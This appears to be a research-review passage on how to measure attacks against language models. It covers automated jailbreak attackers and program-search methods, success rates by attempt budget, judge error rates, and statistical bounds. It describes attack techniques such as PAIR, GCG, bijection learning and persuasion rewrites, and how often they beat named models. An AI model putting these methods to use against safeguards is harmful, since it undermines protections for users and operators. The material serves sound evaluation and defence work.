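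Results on other targets also suggest caution. Against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, further training raised the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without any more training, the retrained attacker succeeded on 73.9% of cases against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, compared with 22.0% for the version never trained on a Muse model.

The success rate on a defended model also depends heavily on the attacker. He and colleagues tested a model trained with SecOPD, a method designed to resist attacks that adapt to the target. They used two search attacks with up to about 250 attempts per task, and the better one succeeded on 30% of tasks. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against the same model in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts. The two studies used different benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference.

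### Searching for a strategy without training

Another way to improve an attacker before its runs is to leave its weights alone and search for a better attack program. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, have a coding agent edit the program that generates jailbreaks. In each cycle, the agent studies the last results, forms a theory about what went wrong and changes the program. The new version runs for five minutes, and three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score

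S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage).

In an ablation on GPT-4.1, attempts succeeded more often when the agent could change more of the program. Over the later cycles of a 30-cycle run, 46% of attempts succeeded when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new techniques, and 79% when it could rewrite anything. Gautam and colleagues ran this ablation on only one target, which was not a frontier model.

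They also collected successful prompts into two fixed sets of 200, one developed on moderately robust models and the other on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The search cost $116 in total. On five models not used in development, the first set succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 23% for the best existing set. However, one of the five, GPT-4.1-mini, is closely related to a model used in development. Without it, the first set's lead falls from 17 percentage points to 8.5.

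*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) searches for complete attack systems instead of fixed prompts. GPT-5 designs three candidate systems in each generation, using an archive of earlier designs and their results. The program tests each candidate on 16 harmful requests, then tests the best one on 50 and adds it to the archive. After at most ten generations, the best designs succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. Yuan and colleagues then used these two designs, unchanged, on commercial models. The table shows the attack success rate and the number of queries per success.

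| Target | Design developed on Qwen3-8B | Design developed on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70%, 52 queries | 100%, 94 queries |
| GPT-5.2 | 44%, 85 queries | 88%, 221 queries |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44%, 53 queries | 48%, 736 queries |

The Llama-2 design succeeded more often but needed many more queries, so developing a good design in advance doesn't remove the need to search during a run. Searching during a run probably also explains much of the difference between the two projects on GPT-5.2, where AutoRISE's better set succeeded only 8.5% of the time. AutoRISE sends each finished prompt as it is, while AgenticRed's systems keep trying new prompts for each request. The projects also used different judges. When people checked 151 of the successes reported by AgenticRed's judge, they agreed with about 91%.

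Both searches depend on a capable model to direct them. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5, AgenticRed barely improved on its starting designs. It also stopped improving after the second generation when the stronger of its two starting designs was removed. GPT-Red's training needed far more computation than the searches, but it produced an attacker that adapts to each target during a run. No published test compares the three using the same total computation.

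Searching for programs doesn't prevent narrow attacks either. Two techniques produced 97% of AutoRISE's successes in its search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, even though its score rewards variety. AgenticRed's designs for Llama-2 used the same kinds of attack template in all ten generations. When Yuan and colleagues, in a separate experiment, rewarded designs whose successful prompts were far apart in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model, the prompts became more varied by that measure. But RL-Hammer's diversity rewards included a similar measure, and its attacker learned to satisfy them without changing its strategy.

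## What does an attack success rate at a given budget tell us?

A tester can calculate several attack success rates from the same record of attempts, depending on what they count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker tries to get ten different quiz answers out of the museum's chatbot. Each answer is a separate goal. The attacker makes four runs at each goal, and a run ends at its first success or after ten attempts.

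| Goals | What happens | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 easy ones | Every run succeeds on its second attempt | 16 | 8 |
| 3 harder ones | One run in four succeeds, on its fifth attempt | 105 | 3 |
| 5 very hard ones | No run succeeds | 200 | 0 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 3% of attempts (11 of 321), 28% of runs (11 of 40) or 50% of goals (5 of 10). The rate per attempt rises to 11% if the tester calculates a rate for each goal and averages the ten rates. The two per-attempt figures differ because runs on easy goals stop early, so those goals supply only 16 of the 321 attempts and have little weight in the 3%.

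Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually give the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. An attacker can therefore raise the rate by making more attempts at each goal, without getting better at attacking.

### Success by number of attempts

Some developers publish the rate at several attempt counts in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. For example, in a recent prompt injection test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

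An attack success rate at one attempt count doesn't determine the rate at higher counts. If the rate were 2% with fewer attempts and every scenario were equally vulnerable, 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 74% of scenarios, but if all the successes came from the same 2% of scenarios, the rate would still be 2%.

In November 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for an older model, Opus 4.5, at three budgets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The table compares these rates with two simple explanations, both of which assume independent attempts.

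| Attempts | Published rate | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | none | almost 100% | 63% |

The published rates rule out the first explanation and fit the second almost exactly, but they don't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. Between ten and 100 attempts, the share of scenarios in which no attack had succeeded fell from 66.4% to 37%. If that share shrinks by the same factor over the next tenfold increase, the success rate at 1,000 attempts will be 79%. Three points are far more informative than one, but we can't tell from them whether the curve has levelled off.

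The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 also reports separate success rates for the different settings in which the model can be attacked. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The card therefore supports very different conclusions for a buyer who wants a coding assistant and one who wants an agent to fill in web forms.

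The single-attempt rates of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 17.8% for Opus 4.6 come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model was easier to attack. A good result on one kind of failure also doesn't imply a good result on another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but in tests of agents without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

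### When can two rates be compared?

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Comparisons of attacks often make a mistake that they liken to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

One of their examples is an attack called Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. Its inventors reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, while GCG succeeded on 31%. They drew 392 replies to each request for their own attack, eight from each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, but they judged a single reply per request for GCG. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time,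 so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 replies to each request under each setting to find out what the settings contribute. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all of them. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly more, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

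Sending the same request repeatedly is therefore a strong baseline. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, on 160 supposedly harmful requests. On Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of the requests, and most of the others on less than 60%. Sending each plain request once succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature and reached 83%. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% may not reflect a real difference, but most of the 17 methods seem to have done worse than repeating the plain request.

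Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful either, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a set may only show that the target is helpful.

The success rate also depends on the attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 2026) ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with each of its three sets of attacker instructions, using one stream at a time and Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker. These are the shares of requests on which PAIR succeeded against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

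| Attacker's instructions | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

A paper could truthfully report 17%, 69% or 88% as PAIR's success rate on this model. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the rate for every setting, together with two summaries. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting works, here 88%. The variant sensitivity measure is

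(best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

The best of the nine settings has an attack success rate of 69%, and the mean over all nine is 39.7%. The difference between the two, divided by the best rate, is 0.425. It would be zero if all the settings worked equally well.

Both summaries compare settings with different budgets. Six of the nine settings in that mean allow only one or two rounds, so they differ from the best setting partly in budget. Among the three settings with three rounds, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls to 0.145. A tester can also raise the sensitivity by including settings that nobody would choose. Union coverage requires trying all three sets of instructions, which takes up to nine queries, while the best single setting takes up to three. Maple and colleagues didn't run the best setting three times for comparison, so some of the 19-point gain may come from the extra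 attempts.

Their table does allow one comparison with the same query limit. On Mistral-7B, trying each of the three sets of instructions once takes three queries and succeeded on 48% of requests. Three rounds with a single set also take at most three queries and succeeded on 53% to 69%, so revising attacks under one set worked better than trying each set once. The result was mixed on the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where trying each set once succeeded on 66% of requests and three rounds with a single set succeeded on 61%, 64% or 75%, depending on the set.

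The spread can be much wider. Maple and colleagues also tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target an invented code and then sends the request in it, with 36 combinations of settings. On Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests and the average one on 16%, but at least one of the 36 succeeded on every request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best combination succeeded on 17% of requests, and at least one combination succeeded on 43%. A defender who tested Llama with only the best combination would have missed more than half of the requests on which the attack could work.

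### How the judge's mistakes add up

Chao and colleagues chose PAIR's judge by testing six candidates on 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of which were jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, and the majority vote determined its label.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless cases flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
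| GCG's rule-based check | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard because they cared most about not calling harmless behaviour a jailbreak. They say it had the lowest false-alarm rate, but the BERT classifier had a lower one, although it missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

A 7% error rate per reply makes a false success likely over many attempts. If the errors were independent, 20 attempts against a target that never failed would produce at least one false success 77% of the time (1 − 0.93^20), and PAIR's full 90 queries would almost guarantee one. The 7% estimate is uncertain because it is based on three or four mistakes in about 50 harmless cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to almost 20%.

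PAIR's results show that Llama Guard's errors aren't independent. Claude 2 received 90 queries on each of 100 behaviours, and Llama Guard flagged none of the 9,000 replies. If it wrongly flagged a constant 7% of replies, it would have flagged about 630. It probably hardly ever misreads a flat refusal and makes its mistakes on particular kinds of reply, such as a story that mentions a crime without explaining how to commit it. Attempts at the same goal tend to draw similar replies, so false successes cluster on some goals and never occur on others. The 77% is therefore too high for a target that refuses flatly, but it may be too low for an attacker that learns from the judge's scores, since such an attacker can end up searching for replies that fool the judge.

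Repeated attempts affect the two kinds of judge error differently. If the judge misses one real failure, the run continues and may produce another. With a 47% miss rate and independent errors, the judge would catch at least one of two real failures 78% of the time. A false alarm ends the run and is counted as a success. If the attacker really succeeds on 2% of attempts, a judge with Llama Guard's error rates would flag 1.1% of attempts correctly and 6.9% wrongly, so only about one reported success in eight would be real.

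Rechecking successes helps. The table shows how much it would help if several judges had Llama Guard's error rates and made their mistakes independently.

| Rule for declaring a success | Harmless replies flagged | False success within 20 attempts | Real failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 7% | 77% | 53% |
| At least two of three judges | 1.4% | 25% | 54% |
| Both of two judges | 0.5% | 9% | 28% |

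Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gains are smaller. At the bank mentioned earlier, a second model accepted 51 of the 274 false successes the first reported, or 19%. If a second judge accepted the same share of Llama Guard's errors, the chance of a false success within 20 attempts would fall from 77% to 23%.

Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues used the two-of-three rule in their pilot, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as judges. Any two judges gave the same score, on a scale from 1 to 5, 41% to 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect the success rate. All three judges agreed on each of the four successes. A tester should therefore measure how often judges agree on success or failure, as well as on the exact score.

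For an agent, a program can often do the second check by looking at what happened, for example whether the agent sent the email, so a persuasive reply doesn't affect the result. Programs make other mistakes, though. One used in OpenAI's training counted Chinese characters as banned symbols. Somebody should therefore still read a sample of the successes.

A judge may also be more accurate on one target than on another. If α is the true success rate of a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

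(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α).

In their example, two targets each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. The published rates fit a judge that catches 76% of the first target's failures and flags 16% of its harmless replies, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second target, the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 30% of harmless replies, which gives 60%. The second target looks 14 points worse, although the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. This can happen with real models. Other researchers found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

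### Measures that charge for effort

Two attacks with the same success rate may differ enormously in what they cost. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a rate that gives late successes less credit, on the grounds that every extra query gives the target's operator another chance to notice the attack. Each goal gets the score

max(0, S − c(K/N)²),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of target queries after the first, N is the maximum for K, and c sets the size of the penalty. ASR-STEP is the average score over all goals. With c = 0.2, a success on the first query scores 1, a success halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the very end scores 0.8.

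They tested three attacks on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench. The third, PAP, rewrites each request once to make it persuasive. Each table cell shows the ordinary attack success rate, followed by ASR-STEP.

| Target | GCG, 250 steps | PAIR, 20 rounds | PAP, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0%, 45.3% | 17.0%, 13.6% | 16.2%, 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0%, 39.0% | 31.0%, 24.8% | 25.0%, 25.0% |
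| Zephyr 7B | 53.0%, 45.1% | 60.0%, 48.0% | 60.8%, 60.8% |

PAIR loses exactly a fifth of its rate in every row, the largest loss the formula allows. That can happen only if every success was counted as using the whole budget. Menon and Cheng write that PAIR used all 20 rounds in their experiments, although they describe an attack as stopping at its first success. Either way, the measure didn't separate early successes from late ones. When Chao and colleagues tested longer streams, most successes came in a stream's first or second round, where the penalty would be almost zero. The way Menon and Cheng counted rounds is a simpler explanation for the uniform loss than their suggestion that PAIR's rounds require more resources than GCG's.

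The formula's penalty also depends on the query limit, so the same effort scores higher when the tester allows more queries. A success after ten extra queries scores 0.95 if the limit is 20 and 0.998 if the limit is 100. Each GCG step tries many candidate texts on the target, so a step isn't a single query. Publishing the success rate after 1, 5, 10 and 20 queries would convey the same information without anyone having to choose a penalty.

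The ordinary rates in that table also show that PAIR's success rate on Vicuna is meaningful only when we know the attacker, the judge and the limits. PAIR succeeded on 17% of behaviours against Vicuna 7B, whereas Chao and colleagues had reported 88% against Vicuna 13B on the same benchmark. Nearly everything else differed between the two tests. The attacker was now Gemma 4 12B, the judge was a larger Gemma model that nobody had calibrated, and the replies could be much longer. PAIR's 20 rounds also did little or no better than PAP's single attempt. Menon and Cheng observed that many of PAIR's revised prompts stayed so close to the original request that the target refused them, which suggests that the attacker was weak.

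*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attack budgets in computation instead of steps. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a target with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply. One step of GCG, which tries 128 candidate texts and computes a gradient, needs about 50 times as many, but a ten-step budget would count the reply and the GCG step as one step each.

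A risk-compute curve shows how quickly risk rises with effort. The attack can make up to ten queries per request. For each limit from one query to ten, the curve plots the average computation spent so far against the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. One summary of the curve is the computation needed to reach 50% success. The table below covers six of the ten models tested and 200 requests from HarmBench. The first figure in each cell is the computation needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations, and the second is the success rate within ten queries. The template attack applies ready-made disguises chosen at random.

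| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20, 99% | 16, 99% | 8, 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400, 73% | 39, 97% | 23, 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | never, 31% | never, 42% | 52, 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after all its training | 504, 54% | 72, 79% | 26, 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | never, 36% | 31, 98% | 21, 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training (SafeRL) | 189, 67% | 45, 75% | 25, 83% |

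More training didn't always make a model safer. Tulu 3 was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and became less robust in the later stages. Qwen's extra safety training helped against PAIR and slightly against templates, but made GCG more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used prompts in ordinary language, which GCG's strings of odd tokens don't resemble. For the safety-trained Qwen, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate differed about fivefold between kinds of harm.

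Plotting attack success rate against budget is most useful when two models' curves cross. Under PAIR, the original Qwen3 4B was more robust than the safety-trained version at low budgets but less robust at higher ones. Two testers with different budgets could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, each correctly for their own budget.

GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version, mostly because the larger model takes more computation to run. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation. The drop in the success rate within ten queries, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant.

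The absolute figures also need checking. The published formula, applied to typical text lengths, gives about 32 trillion operations for a single call to the judge. Half a dozen of the totals that are supposed to include the judge's compute are smaller than that. If the judge's share is wrong, comparisons between low-compute attacks or between small models could change noticeably.

The best unit for an attack budget depends on the threat. Queries, the unit Menon and Cheng use, suit cases where an operator watches for suspicious traffic, because the operator sees queries but not the attacker's computation. Computation suits an attacker that prepares its work on its own machines. Tokens suit attacks on a commercial service, where the attacker pays for them.

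### What does it show when the attacker finds nothing?

A run without successes doesn't mean that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is zero. The largest p at which K independent attempts would all fail at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^K = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

p = 3 / K.

All 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in the coding environment failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1.5% per attempt. Even at that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

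The bound also depends on what is counted. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If these are a fair sample of a larger set of scenarios, the bound is 3/129, so the same attack might still work in up to 2.3% of that set. This limits the share of scenarios in which the attack works, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Ten failed attempts at each of 50 goals make 500 failures, which bound the average success rate at 0.6%. Any single goal has only ten failures, so its exact bound is 26%.

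When the attacker uses feedback, each attempt depends on the ones before, so attempts are not independent. The tester can instead count whole runs, as long as the attacker's memory is reset between them. If the judge finds no successful attack in 30 runs, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10% per run. The bound is higher if the judge misses some successful attacks. For example, if it catches only 53% of them, as Llama Guard did in PAIR's test, the bound after K runs rises from 3/K to 5.7/K.

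The bound applies only to the attacker that was tested, however many attempts it made. Yin and colleagues' attacker failed 1,800 times against GPT-5.6-Terra, which gives an upper bound of 0.17% on its success rate per attempt. After further training, its success rate was 1.9%, 11 times the bound. The bound also applies only to the kind of feedback the attacker received, since an attacker that sees only refusals may fail where one that reads the target's reasoning would succeed.

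### What a report has to state

Nobody can interpret a success rate without five facts: the attack budget and its unit, what resets and when, what feedback the attacker gets, which model attacks, and who or what judges. For the email sorter, an adequate statement might look like this (the results are invented):

> The attacker, a named version of an open-weight model, could query the target up to 20 times for each of 50 goals. It received the target's label, confidence and one-line reason, but no reasoning trace. The target's session was reset before every attempt, and the attacker's memory was reset before every goal. A program checked the label and the required sentence, and a person read every success. The attacker succeeded on 3 goals at the first attempt, on 9 within five attempts and on 14 within 20, using 800 target queries in total.

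Readers can calculate from this that the attacker succeeded on 28% of goals and 1.75% of attempts, and see that the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

The description of the attacker should include its failures, such as refusals to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues estimate that ordinary models refuse about 85% of such requests. Even their specially trained attacker refused three times, always when the target was Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer real attacks than the other two targets. Without that detail, a reader would mistake the attacker's refusals for successful defenses by Gemini. The description of the judge should include its error rates on each target and each attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, because one overall accuracy figure can hide the kind of bias in their example.

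The tester should also record every attempt, with its input, reply, verdict and cost. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates. With a full record, another researcher can calculate the rate per attempt, run or goal, apply a stricter judge, or count only the first ten queries and compare the result with a test that allowed ten.
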